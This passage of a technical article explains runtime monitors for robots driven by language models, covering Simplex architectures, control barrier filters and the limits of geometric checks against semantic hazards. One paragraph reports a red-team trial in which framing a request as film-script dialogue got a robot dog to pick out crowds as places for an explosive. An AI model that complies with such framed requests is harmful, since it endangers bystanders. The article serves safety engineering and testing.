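# Monitoring hazards of meaning in robots driven by language models

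## How a simple monitor guards a robot controller that cannot be verified

In the 2020s roboticists began to drive robots with language models, which turn an instruction such as "clear the table" into steps or movements for the robot. These models can handle objects and phrasings that no programmer foresaw, but nobody can prove in advance what they will output. Engineers therefore often place a monitor between the model and the motors. It checks each proposed plan or motion and passes, changes or blocks it, usually by comparing distances, speeds and forces with fixed limits. These checks work well against collisions, but they don't stop a robot from smoothly and gently pouring bleach into a drinking glass. To prevent that, a monitor has to interpret the scene, and it is an open question whether a monitor that does so can stay simple enough to trust.

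Runtime assurance means guarding an unverified controller during operation with a trusted monitor and a safe fallback. The practice is older than language models, and the unverified part need not be software. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a flight over Arizona in May 2016 on which a student pilot passed out in a hard turn. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up. The system used the state of the aircraft, a terrain map and one recovery manoeuvre, with no model of the pilot.

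### Two ways a language model drives a robot

A language model can act as a planner for a robot that has a library of skills, which are short conventional programs with names like "go to", "pick up" and "pour". Given an instruction and a picture or description of the room, the model writes a list of steps, such as "go to the counter, pick up the jug, pour into the glass". Ordinary control software then runs each skill. A monitor can check this readable plan before the robot moves, but a word like "pour" does not specify details such as the path of the arm or the height of the jug.

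A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and an instruction and outputs motions directly, so the monitor has no plan to read. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) traces the approach to the RT series of models, whose designers represented robot actions as tokens, the units in which a language model produces text. OpenVLA and the π series followed. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) define each output of a VLA as seven numbers, which give the velocity of the robot's hand, its rotational velocity and a command for the gripper. Their simulated arm ran at twenty control steps a second, which gives a monitor a twentieth of a second to check each output.

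In both forms the model is the controller, the component that proposes what the robot does, and a safety case has to treat it as unreliable. In civil aviation, for example, certifiers demand evidence about any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours, according to Hobbs and colleagues. A billion hours is roughly 114,000 years, so test runs alone will not provide that evidence, and a large neural network can rarely be verified by mathematical proof.

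### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, the best-known design for runtime assurance, was developed in the 1990s because factories were afraid to upgrade their software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that never installed a process improvement its own researchers had demonstrated, because the technician who wrote the control code had left and the last attempt to modify it had stopped production. The usual protection, running copies of a program on several computers and taking the majority output, did not help because the copies share design errors. It also makes upgrades difficult. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the vote cancels the upgrade, and if they upgrade the majority, any new bug wins the vote.

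Sha and his co-workers instead let the new component run and kept a simple, trusted one as a backup. In a demonstration, they balanced an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran, even in ways that introduced bugs. They reported that the changes could improve the balancing but could not make it worse.

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, name three parts: an uncertified advanced controller (the controller), a baseline controller that engineers certify beforehand (the fallback), and a certified decision module that switches between them (the monitor). One common version of this architecture repeats the following steps at every clock tick.

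1. The controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor computes, from a model of the robot's physics, the state that the robot would reach by the next tick if it executed that command.
3. If the fallback could still keep the robot safe from that state onwards, the monitor passes the command unchanged.
4. Otherwise the monitor discards the command and the fallback acts, for instance by braking to a standstill.
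5. The controller regains control when its commands pass the check again or, in more cautious designs, when a separate release condition holds.

Most of the difficulty is in step 3. The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still prevent harm. Checking that the next state is free of harm is not enough, because machines have inertia. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer brake in time.

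A monitor can guard a controller without trusting it, and Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, uses sorting to explain why. Programmers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that they cannot verify. They run the fast one, allowing it to rearrange items but never to add, alter or delete any, and then check in a single pass whether the list is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is therefore correct however the fast sorting is done, even if a person does it by hand. Sha calls this "using simplicity to control complexity" and finds the same idea in the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight software should keep the aircraft within the range that older, simpler control laws derived from the 747 can handle.

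A robot arm is harder to guard than a list, because a bad motion cannot be inspected and discarded afterwards, but the same logic applies. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a variant in which even the fallback controller is unverified. The monitor always stores a sequence of commands that it has already checked and that keeps the system safe forever, such as "steer to the roadside and stop". It replaces that sequence only with another that has passed the same check. Because the first sequence and every replacement are safe, by induction the system has a safe one at every step, regardless of what either controller outputs. The proof assumes that the check is correct and that the model of the physics is accurate, and these are the assumptions a sceptic should question.

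The monitor must also keep working if the controller's side crashes or is hacked. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) run their neural networks under Linux in one virtual machine and put sensing, actuation, the monitor and the fallback in another. The two virtual machines share a single chip but are strictly isolated from each other.

The trusted computing base for a safety property is the set of all components whose faults could break that property. Mehmood and colleagues point out that in the original Simplex design, this base includes the monitor and the fallback but not the controller, however large the controller grows.

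A monitor that rejects everything satisfies the safety theorem but makes the robot useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a companion result: if the controller, fallback and monitor are good enough, the controller stays in command at every step. In practice, the robot's usefulness depends on how often the monitor raises false alarms by blocking safe actions. One pilot told researchers studying the F-16 system that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions", which makes sense because the system can't prevent collisions once pilots have switched it off.

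The Simplex architecture is still the default design after thirty years. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for machines that use language models and vision-language-action models (VLAs), with a Simplex architecture as its runtime layer.

### Safety filters and the barrier condition

Switching to a fallback controller is abrupt. A Simplex monitor near its limit may switch repeatedly between controller and fallback, which wears out actuators, and a car whose only intervention is full braking is unpleasant to ride in. A safety filter, in the narrower and more useful sense of the term, is a monitor that replaces an unsafe command with the closest command that meets its constraints. Some writers use the term for any runtime assurance. If the controller commands a fast diagonal motion and only the forward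 part is dangerous, the filter reduces the forward part and leaves the sideways part unchanged.

To do this the filter needs a mathematical description of "safe". The safe set is a collection of states, with positions and speeds included, in which no constraint is broken and from which the robot can avoid breaking one later. Forward invariance is the property that a system which starts in the set never leaves it. Designers usually describe the set with a function h of the state that is non-negative inside the set and zero on its edge. Keeping the robot safe then means keeping h from going below zero, and the filter enforces this through the control barrier condition:

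dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under a given command, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, often a constant times h. Far inside the set, where h is large, the condition lets h fall quickly. Close to the edge h may fall only slowly, and on the edge it must not fall. If at every point of the set there is a permitted command that satisfies the condition, h is a control barrier function. At each step the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find, among all commands that satisfy the condition, the one nearest to what the controller proposed.

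Suppose a robot arm moves straight towards a person who is standing still. Let h be the distance between the robot's hand and the person minus a margin of 0.3 metres, and let α(h) be h times one per second. When the hand approaches at speed v, h falls at rate v, so the condition reduces to v ≤ h, with v in metres per second and h in metres. The controller commands 0.8 m/s throughout.

- At a distance of 1.3 m, h is 1.0 and the filter allows up to 1.0 m/s. The command passes untouched.
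- At a distance of 0.5 m, h is 0.2 and the filter allows 0.2 m/s. It cuts the command to a quarter.

The limit begins to slow the hand at 1.1 m. From there the hand takes about 1.4 seconds to reach the half-metre mark and keeps slowing, so it approaches the margin without ever crossing it. With a larger constant in α, the arm would brake later and harder. If the person instead walks towards the robot at 0.5 m/s, then at half a metre the hand must retreat at 0.3 m/s or faster to satisfy the condition. If there is a wall behind the arm, there may be no command that achieves this. The guarantee then no longer holds, so filters need a fallback too.

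The example also assumes that the arm can change its speed instantly. When the commands are accelerations, h cannot be distance alone, because an acceleration has no immediate effect on the rate at which distance changes, and the condition then places no limit on the command. The function h must also depend on speed. For a vehicle that can brake at 1 m/s², Hobbs and colleagues in effect arrive at h = 2d − v², where d is the distance to the obstacle and v is the approach speed. The fastest safe speed is then √(2d), which is 2 m/s at two metres and 1 m/s at half a metre. Such a formula is harder to find for a real arm with six or seven joints, and finding a large safe set is the main work in building this kind of filter.

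### What a geometric envelope covers

A safe set defined only by positions, distances, speeds, forces and joint limits is a geometric envelope. It can guard against many of the hazards around a robot by keeping the arm from striking people, furniture or itself, capping the speed of the hand, limiting how hard the gripper squeezes, and keeping the robot within its part of the room. The rover that Nesti and colleagues tested has such an envelope, with configurable limits on speed, position and distance to obstacles. They chose these limits because it was hard to write equations that included every unsafe situation.

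Some limits rest on better measurements than others. Joint encoders measure the arm's posture and speed, and force sensors or motor currents indicate contact. These instruments are cheap and well understood, and they measure the robot itself. Measuring the distance to a person, however, requires a depth camera or a laser scanner (LiDAR) and software that picks a body out of the points. Those sensors and that software then also become part of the trusted computing base.

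Hu and colleagues apply a barrier filter to VLAs. They wrap the robot's hand and an obstacle in ellipsoids, use the distance between the ellipsoids as h, and filter each VLA command through the condition above. On their own simulated benchmark, with 32 scenarios and 1,600 episodes, they report an improvement of more than 50% in obstacle avoidance over existing models, and a gain of nearly 10% in completed tasks. They also prove that the hand cannot hit the obstacle, assuming that the system has identified the right obstacle and that the ellipsoid fully encloses it. The proof is sound, but its first assumption depends on a neural network, because a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, names the single obstacle to avoid. The proof also covers only the hand, not the rest of the arm. In newer work, *VLPSA* (2026) aims at safety for the robot's full body, and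 *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) aims to repair unsafe VLA commands with a barrier filter.

Better sensors and tighter ellipsoids would close some of these gaps, but h would still depend only on geometry and miss dangers that come from anything else. In the worked example, the calculation lets the hand move at 0.2 m/s half a metre from a person, whether it holds a sponge or an open bottle of drain cleaner. Hu and colleagues observe that traditional barriers treat every object as the same kind of obstacle.

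## What makes a hazard semantic, and why geometry cannot express it

Changing the formula for h would not help the barrier filter distinguish a sponge from an open bottle of drain cleaner, because any formula that takes the same distances and speeds as input returns the same number for both.

### Same geometry, different danger

Let x stand for everything a geometric monitor takes in, such as joint angles and speeds, distances to people and obstacles, and the force at the gripper. A hazard is semantic relative to x if two situations can have the same x throughout the same motion even though only one of them is safe. Two such situations form a matched pair.

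*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of such pairs, gives the example of a robot handing a baby either a toy, which is harmless, or a knife, which is not. Suppose the two objects have the same length and weight, and the arm moves each of them forward at 0.2 m/s, stops at the same point and opens the gripper. The monitor receives the same readings throughout both handovers, so no limit on speed, distance or force can block the knife without also blocking the toy.

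Whether a pair is matched relative to x depends on which variables x includes. A toy car and a knife have different shapes, so a monitor with a good 3D scan of the held object could tell them apart by geometry alone. If engineers add shape to x, this pair is no longer matched. But a plastic play knife with the same outline as a real one would still match it, because the two differ in material. Each variable added to x separates some pairs and leaves others matched. Two rings may be physically identical even though one is rubbish and the other belongs to somebody's grandmother. For this reason, Chen and colleagues judge the combination of the instruction, the object's role and the scene, rather than labelling any object as safe or unsafe in itself.

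*AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a robot tilts a kettle of boiling water in the same way whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. The scenes still differ in geometry, because the hand has a position, and a monitor with reliable hand tracking could stop the pour with a rule about distance. In a true matched pair, the hand would be under the spout both times, with cold water to rinse it in one case and boiling water in the other. Even then, a monitor could tell the two cases apart if x included the reading from a thermometer in the kettle.

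Roboticists more often define the term through examples or common sense. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a limit on the robot's hand semantic if it comes from a high-level concept, such as the rule that a filled cup of water must not pass over electronic devices. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "decision safety" and lists "not pouring coffee too fast" among the demands that low-level constraints cannot capture. The relative definition classifies the coffee example differently. For a given cup, filled to a given level, pouring too fast means tilting too fast, and a limit on the rate of tilt is as geometric as a limit on the speed of the arm. Geometry leaves out how full the cup is and whether the coffee is hot. Many everyday hazards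 likewise have a part that a simple limit can handle and a part that it cannot. It is worth separating the two before assigning the whole hazard to a component that interprets scenes.

### The best that a geometric monitor can do

The argument that geometry cannot catch semantic hazards is short.

1. A geometric monitor computes its output from x alone.
2. In a matched pair, x is the same in both situations.
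3. The monitor therefore gives the same output in both. It blocks both or passes both.
4. If it blocks both, it catches the unsafe case and raises a false alarm on the safe one. If it passes both, it misses the unsafe case and raises no false alarm.
5. Over any collection of matched pairs, the share of unsafe cases that it blocks (its detection rate, which is one minus the miss rate) therefore equals its false alarm rate.

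This is true whatever computation the monitor performs. Even a neural network trained on a million handovers does no better than chance on matched pairs if it receives only x.

A sceptic should question the second premise, because real situations rarely come in geometrically identical pairs. A gripper closes further on a knife handle than on a teddy bear, and a geometric monitor can use such regularities. How much they help depends on a quantity called the total variation distance.

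Take the distribution of x over all unsafe cases and the distribution of x over all safe ones. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probabilities that they assign to any one set of states. It is 0 when the distributions coincide and 1 when they do not overlap at all. Now let A be the set of states in which the monitor blocks. The detection rate is the probability of A in unsafe cases, and the false alarm rate is the probability of A in safe cases. Since A is only one of the sets over which the distance takes the maximum,

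detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ total variation distance

This is a standard result about statistical tests. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) applies it to privacy attacks on generative models and credits it to 2015 work by Kairouz and colleagues. *DOCTOR* (2021), a paper on detecting classifier errors, contains the matching result for the best possible detector, whose miss rate and false alarm rate sum to exactly one minus the distance.

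Suppose that the only useful geometric clue in a handover is how far the gripper is open, and that the cases divide as follows.

| Gripper opening | Share of unsafe handovers | Share of safe handovers |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 cm | 60% | 40% |
| 2 to 5 cm | 30% | 35% |
| Over 5 cm | 10% | 25% |

The columns differ by 20, −5 and −15 percentage points. Half the sum of the absolute differences is 20 points, so the distance is 0.2. The best monitor blocks every handover with an opening under 2 cm. It catches 60% of the unsafe handovers and blocks 40% of the safe ones, and this 20-point difference is the largest the bound allows. If 10 handovers in 1,000 are unsafe, this monitor stops 6 of them and 396 safe ones.

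Other settings reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. To catch 95% of the unsafe handovers, the monitor has to block everything under 5 cm and half of the rest, which blocks 87.5% of the safe handovers. If the household tolerates false alarms on only 5% of safe handovers, the monitor catches at most 7.5% of the unsafe ones. Further clues, such as the recipient's height or the drawer the object came from, would raise the distance above 0.2. But they reflect one household's habits and fail when someone leaves a paring knife in the toy box.

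### Knives

Force limits deal with only part of the problem of knives. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German accident insurers, lists how hard an industrial robot that works next to people may press on each part of the body. When the robot clamps a body part, the limit is 140 newtons for a hand, 110 for the abdomen and 65 for the face. Ní Annaidh, Cassidy and colleagues (2020), in *A combined experimental and numerical study of stab-penetration forces*, used machines to drive household knives into pig skin, polyurethane and a few samples of human skin. Slow blades went through at 15 to 17 newtons, and blades moving at a metre per second or more went through at 10 to 12. A robot that stays within the limit for hands can therefore push about eight times harder than a slow knife needs to pierce skin.

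A low speed is not enough either. In *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2011) mounted a kitchen knife on a robot arm and moved it into a block of silicone at 0.25 m/s, the speed then recommended for collaborative robots. When the arm did not react to the contact, the blade went in 35 millimetres.

But the German guide also limits pressure, which depends on how sharp an object is. The limit for the palm is 260 newtons per square centimetre. The tip of the cook's knife that Ní Annaidh and colleagues measured has a radius of 0.21 millimetres. If the tip is treated as a flat disc, it reaches the limit at about a third of a newton, roughly the weight of a slice of bread. So a monitor with the exact shape of the tip could rule out dangerous contact without any concept of a knife.

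In practice, the monitor has no data on that shape. A wrist sensor measures force but not the area over which it acts. In a factory, engineers choose the tool in advance, and the guide tells them to avoid points and sharp edges. It expressly excludes household robots, which pick up whatever objects are in the home. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, point out that the thresholds in the newer standard EN ISO 10218-2:2025 come from blunt impacts and do not extend to edged or pointed contact. To help fill this gap, they struck pig feet with a wedge, an edge and a thin metal sheet at 1 to 2 m/s. They counted 80 skin cuts at an impact angle of 70 degrees and 27 at 45 degrees. A blade's direction is therefore a useful geometric variable, provided that the monitor's model of the scene includes the blade.

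Objects with similar coarse shapes can pose different hazards. From across a table, closed scissors and screwdrivers look as long and thin as a knife, but in the tests by Ní Annaidh and colleagues they bounced off at one metre per second and left no visible damage. A knife differs in its tip, which is a fraction of a millimetre wide, too fine for most depth cameras on robots to resolve. Recognising the object as a knife therefore substitutes for measuring its tip, which the robot cannot do.

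The angle at which a robot presents an object is also geometric. *ContactHandover* (2024) describes a robot that computes where and at what angle to hold out an object so that the receiver can reach it comfortably and the parts people prefer to grasp are close to them. For a knife, this should mean presenting the handle first.

A robot can hand a knife to a three-year-old handle first, moving slowly and pressing on nothing, and the child can still cut herself a minute later. To prevent this, the monitor needs to establish that the object is a knife and that the recipient is a small child. Height is a fair clue to age, though a seated adult can be as low as a standing child. Kim and colleagues write that physical safety filters cannot infer that a "knife handoff" is dangerous in context. They are right about the recipient, but the claim is too strong for the blade, because a filter with the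 right measurements could do a good deal to make handling it safer.

### Chemicals

A good enough camera could detect the danger from a knife, but it cannot see inside an opaque bottle or distinguish clear liquids in a glass. Simple sensors can measure some properties of a liquid. For example, if a mug's empty weight is known, a force sensor in the robot's wrist can measure whether it is full, which is enough to set a limit on tilt. But water and household bleach weigh nearly the same, so a monitor that has to keep bleach out of drinking glasses must get the liquid's identity from another source.

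Chen and colleagues used this in trials on a real robot arm, which they instructed to mix cleaning agents. They used stand-ins that kept the look and wording of the dangerous task but removed the physical risk. Because the robot made the motions of a hazardous task without the hazard, each trial was in effect the safe half of a matched pair.

Whether an action is hazardous can also depend on past events. Pouring some bleach into a bucket of water is a routine step in cleaning, but if somebody has already poured an acidic descaler into the bucket, the same pour releases chlorine gas. Both buckets hold clear liquid to the same height, so their camera images can be the same as well as their geometry. The bound applies to images as well as distances. If the safe and unsafe cases produce the same distribution of images, no monitor that works from the current image can separate them, however much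 it has learned about kitchens. The robot's log may contain the missing fact if the robot poured the descaler, but if a person did, the only trace may be an empty bottle on the counter.

The harm can also come long after the motion. The barrier condition works only with a quantity that shrinks as harm approaches. When a robot pours bleach into a glass and somebody drinks it an hour later, no distance, speed or force comes near a limit during the pour. A designer would have to declare "bleach in a drinking glass" an unsafe state, which is defined by what the things are.

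Hospital records contain accidents of the same kind. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on a family of robot models, reproduces an injury report about a three-year-old boy who had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The safety benchmark in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) takes its scenarios partly from such reports. A robot can pick a pill case off the floor and set it on a low table gently and accurately, but whether this is safe depends on what the case contains and whether a child lives in the house.

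Geometric limits can still prevent a useful share of the hazards from liquids. Brunke and colleagues have a robot keep a cup of water upright and out of the space above a laptop. Once the system has established that the cup holds water and that the object below it is a laptop, both requirements are limits on position and angle. A gas sensor would be a simple backup against chlorine, although it reacts only after the chemicals have mixed.

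### Private rooms

A rule that keeps a robot out of the bedroom is mostly geometric, even though it seems to depend on meaning. Someone draws a line across the doorway on the robot's map, and h becomes the distance to that line, so no component has to recognise a bedroom. A barrier filter can then keep the robot outside just as it keeps it away from a wall, as long as the robot's estimate of its own position is right.

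Few households would be happy with such a simple rule. They are more likely to want a robot that cleans the bathroom when it is empty and stays out of the bedroom at night, unless someone calls for help. Parts of this are easy to monitor, since a clock gives the time, a motion detector or door switch gives a fair indication of whether someone is inside, and a person's position is a geometric quantity. Identifying the person is harder, because a resident who wants her tea and a guest who is getting dressed can stand in the same spot.

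Consent is even harder to express in geometry. Suppose a woman is lying in the same bed at the same hour on two evenings. On Monday she calls the robot in, and on Tuesday she tells it to stay out. When the robot reaches the door, its map, distances and camera images are the same on both evenings. The only difference is what she said a minute earlier. To act on that, the monitor needs her words and the identity of the speaker. It also needs a rule about whose word counts if two people share the room, and a way to register that she has changed her mind.

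Chen and colleagues define privacy hazards as the unauthorised exposure of sensitive information, and they modelled confidential documents as props for their scenes. A robot in the hallway can intrude by filming a bedroom through an open door, without crossing any line on the map. A limit on where the camera points, which is also a geometric rule, would prevent that. It would not help when the robot has to tidy papers on a desk. A payslip and a takeaway menu can be the same size and lie in the same place, so a monitor can tell them apart only by reading them, and the owner of the payslip objects to having it read.

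Kim and colleagues put such matters in a separate category, human-centred safety, which they define as conformance to human intent, norms and expectations. They argue that perceived safety is too subjective and personal to encode in fixed constraints. That is plausible for comfort and trust, but access to rooms seems easier to encode, because people can state who may enter and when, and much of what they state can be checked with a map and a clock.

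### Ordinary acts with a harmful purpose

Sometimes nothing in the scene is dangerous, and the harm comes from what a person intends to do with the result. Barez describes a trial in which he and his colleagues got a commercial robot dog to pick out crowds of people as the best places for an explosive device. The robots they tested rejected blunt commands such as "hit that person", but complied when the researchers presented a request as dialogue for a film script.

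A robot that looks for crowds so the city can put up a first-aid tent can walk the same route, record the same images and mark the same spots on the map as one that looks for crowds for a harmful purpose. Labeling every object in the street correctly would not distinguish the two errands either, because the objects are the same.

The monitor needs the reason for the request, which it can get only from a conversation that the user controls. If a user planning an attack asks only about first-aid tents, and asks as an honest official would, everything that reaches the monitor, including the words, has the same distribution in the safe and unsafe cases, so the total variation distance is zero. Current systems fall well short of that limit, because the film-script trick worked even though the request mentioned the explosive. Better monitors could catch such requests. Protection against a careful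 liar has to come from elsewhere, such as controls on who may give the robot orders.

Kim and colleagues state that action-level mechanisms cannot reason about harmful intent, which is fully true here. Geometric rules can only make crude exclusions. For example, a keep-out zone around a stadium stops both the attacker's robot and the first-aid robot.

### Adding labels to the state

Semantic hazards can be expressed formally, because an engineer is free to choose x and can add the missing facts to the state. A simple rule then covers the knife by blocking the handover if the object is a knife and the recipient is a small child. Once the labels are in place, the rule that uses them can be as short and as easy to verify as a speed limit.

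Evidence from software suggests that extra variables can make a large difference. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) examines programs that AI agents had written for tasks such as playing arcade games and compiling reports. In four of five task domains, the programs' own checks missed at least half of the failures that followed a change in the environment. Adding checks on relations between variables in the execution records, without changing the programs, eliminated most of the misses, even when the 32 added relations were drawn at random. In the report-writing domain, however, a general monitor built from records of normal runs missed 61% of the failures because the changes there affected things it did not record, such as formats and identities.

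The relations that helped were already in the programs' records. A kitchen keeps no record of which bottle holds bleach, so some component has to produce that label from sensor data, and its errors carry over into the rule. Suppose a recogniser applies the label "knife" to 95% of knives and 2% of toys. For handovers with identical geometry, the distance between the label distributions is 0.93, and no rule that works from the label can separate knives from toys better than that. If the 1,000 handovers in the earlier example were 10 knives and 990 toys, all for small children, the monitor would stop nine or ten of the knives and about 20 of the toys. The gripper rule stopped 6 knives and 396 toys. This large improvement comes entirely from the recogniser, as does the remaining error. Even with a rule that has been proved correct, one knife in twenty would reach a child.

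The number of labels and rules is another difficulty. Brunke and colleagues work with 12 spatial relations, such as "above" and "around". With 200 kinds of object, there are 480,000 combinations of a held object, a nearby object and a relation between them, even without accounting for who is in the room or what happened earlier. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* calls the constraints of semantic safety "innumerable". Writing them all by hand is impractical, so Brunke and colleagues have a language model generate them.

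*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) quotes the reason roboticists gave in 2009 for not building Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into their machines: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Language models can now process rules in English, and the paper's method uses them to write rules from examples of undesirable situations. But a robot can't apply a rule about bleach until something links the word "bleach" to a particular bottle in front of it, a step called grounding. A barcode on the bottle can do this without a neural network, but only for bottles that somebody has tagged.

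### Forbidding whatever might be dangerous

The monitor could also block both halves of a matched pair instead of telling them apart. Its miss rate on those pairs would then be zero, and no component would have to interpret anything. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much useful work the monitor would block.

In the gripper example, a monitor that catches all 10 unsafe handovers has to block all 990 safe ones, so the household loses 99 useful handovers for each harmful one prevented. Physical limits set for the worst case also block useful tasks. If a robot has to treat every object as a cook's knife, the pressure limit for the palm allows it to press with about a third of a newton. A 300-gram mug weighs about three newtons, so the robot could not set one down in an open hand. If it has to treat every held object as a full cup of water, it cannot carry a dry sponge over a laptop,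 which Brunke and colleagues rightly permit. If it may never enter the bathroom, it cannot clean there or reach someone who has fallen.

Injury researchers face the same trade-off even when a hazard is purely geometric. According to *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024), applying thresholds from experiments on clamped hands to every contact, as a worst case, provides an excellent basis for safety but limits the robot's efficiency, because a hand that is free to move away may suffer less injury. The paper's remedy is to measure free contacts separately, so that each kind of contact can have its own limit.

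A blanket ban makes sense when nobody needs the robot to do what it forbids. A robot that folds laundry, for example, doesn't need to open the knife drawer. Barez argues for zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, and a physical emergency brake, so that safety does not depend on the AI being right. Such zones would barely hinder a robot that carries linen along a hospital corridor, but they would prevent a robot from handing people things or helping them dress. Its users would soon have the same reason as the F-16 pilots to switch the monitor off.

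Wide margins around people also don't prevent harm that happens later. A robot in a kitchen, ten metres from the nearest person, can pour bleach into a drinking glass without entering any protected zone. A designer who relies on geometry alone can prevent this only by forbidding the robot to pour anything into a glass.

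## Filters that turn the meaning of a scene into limits on motion

A designer can use neural networks to identify which objects in a room are dangerous together, convert the result into a forbidden region or a speed limit, and pass that to an ordinary barrier filter. The filter then keeps water out of the space above a laptop the same way it keeps the robot from hitting a wall, so the designer doesn't have to ban every pour into a glass. Brunke and colleagues built such a system for a robot arm with seven joints, and they illustrate each stage with a cup of water near a laptop.

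### From camera images to a forbidden region

Before the arm moves, a camera takes 50 to 200 pictures of the scene from different positions, recording colour and depth. A segmentation network divides each picture into pieces, one per object. The system uses the depth readings to turn each piece into a cloud of points in space, then merges pieces from different pictures if they lie in the same place and look alike. It has not yet labelled any of the objects, including the laptop.

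To name the laptop, the system uses CLIP, a network that converts pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting description get similar lists. The system compares the laptop's list with those of 200 categories of indoor objects and picks the category with the closest match. It always picks one, so an object missing from the categories gets the name of something else, and a bottle of bleach may well be labeled "bottle".

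A language model (GPT-4o) then receives a short description of the scene, the name of the held object and the name of one object nearby. For a cup of water and a laptop, it should return three results:

- an unsafe spatial relation: (laptop, above)
- a behaviour: (laptop, caution)
- a condition on the hand's pose: constrained rotation

The model should return no restrictions for a dry sponge. It works here from the words of the request, which already include "cup of water", and none of the perception steps in the paper checks whether the cup is full.

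The system asks a separate question for each pairing of an object with one of 12 spatial relations, repeats each question several times, and takes the majority answer. A cluttered table with 17 objects, which Brunke and colleagues also tried, requires about 200 questions before repeats.

The relation "above" still has to become a region. The system copies the laptop's point cloud, moves the copy up beyond the arm's reach, and fits a smooth closed surface around the original and the copy together. The surface is a superquadric, which has the formula

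g(x, y, z) = (|x/a|^(2/ε₂) + |y/b|^(2/ε₂))^(ε₂/ε₁) + |z/c|^(2/ε₁)

Here x, y and z give the position of the robot's hand relative to the centre of the shape, and a, b and c are the shape's half-widths. The shape is an ellipsoid when both exponents are 1 and almost a box when both are near 0. The value of g is below 1 inside the shape and above 1 outside it, so h = g − 1 is a standard barrier function. An open laptop gets separate shapes for the keyboard and the screen, because one shape around both would fit badly.

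### Correcting the command

The rest of the method is an ordinary control barrier filter. The commands u are the velocities of the seven joints, and they must satisfy dh/dt ≥ −α(h) for every forbidden region. The "caution" label makes α smaller, so the hand approaches more slowly.

In one demonstration, Brunke and colleagues compared α(h) = h² with a cautious version, α(h) = h²/4. Suppose the forbidden shape is an ellipsoid that reaches 20 cm from its centre, and the cup approaches along that axis. Then h = (x/0.2)² − 1, with x in metres, and the condition allows these speeds:

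| Distance to the boundary | h | Normal limit | Cautious limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 3.00 | 45 cm/s | 11 cm/s |
| 10 cm | 1.25 | 10 cm/s | 2.6 cm/s |
| 2 cm | 0.21 | 0.4 cm/s | 0.1 cm/s |

*Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) uses a vision-language model (VLM) to adjust only α, which sets how conservative a mobile robot's barrier is. For obstacles with the same geometry, the robot left 0.405 metres more room for a human than for a harmless object, whereas filters without vision left the same room for both. The VLM took 0.158 seconds on average and the control loop ran every 0.0167 seconds, so the loop used the latest available answer without waiting for a new one. As long as the adjusted α keeps its required form, a wrong answer makes the robot too cautious or not cautious enough near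 an obstacle but leaves the barrier in place.

In the system for the arm, an optimisation runs 45 times a second and finds the joint velocities that

minimise ‖u − u_cmd‖² + w·L(u)

subject to the barrier conditions for the forbidden regions, the obstacles, the arm's own links and the joint limits. Here u_cmd is the proposed command. The term L(u) grows when the hand turns away from the orientation in which it picked up the object, or turns quickly, and the weight w is zero when the hand may rotate freely.

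Brunke and colleagues made the keep-upright condition a penalty because a hard limit could leave the optimisation without a solution. The optimisation can therefore trade keeping the cup upright against following the command. In a single-joint version of the formula, the penalty behaves like a spring. Under a steady command to tilt, the cup settles at an angle proportional to the commanded speed, and a high enough speed spills the water. In their experiment, the active penalty cut the hand's median rotation speed by about 75%.

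The barrier conditions provably keep the arm out of every forbidden region if the hand starts outside them all, nothing else moves and the arm executes the optimisation's solution exactly. A solution always exists in this case, because standing still satisfies the conditions (dh/dt is zero and −α(h) is zero or less). The proof takes the shapes as given, so it doesn't cover the segmentation, the names, the language model's answers or the fit of the shape around the laptop, and none of those stages has an error bound. It also doesn't apply if the arm picks up the cup from the lid of the laptop, since the hand then starts inside the region.

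### What "no violations" measures

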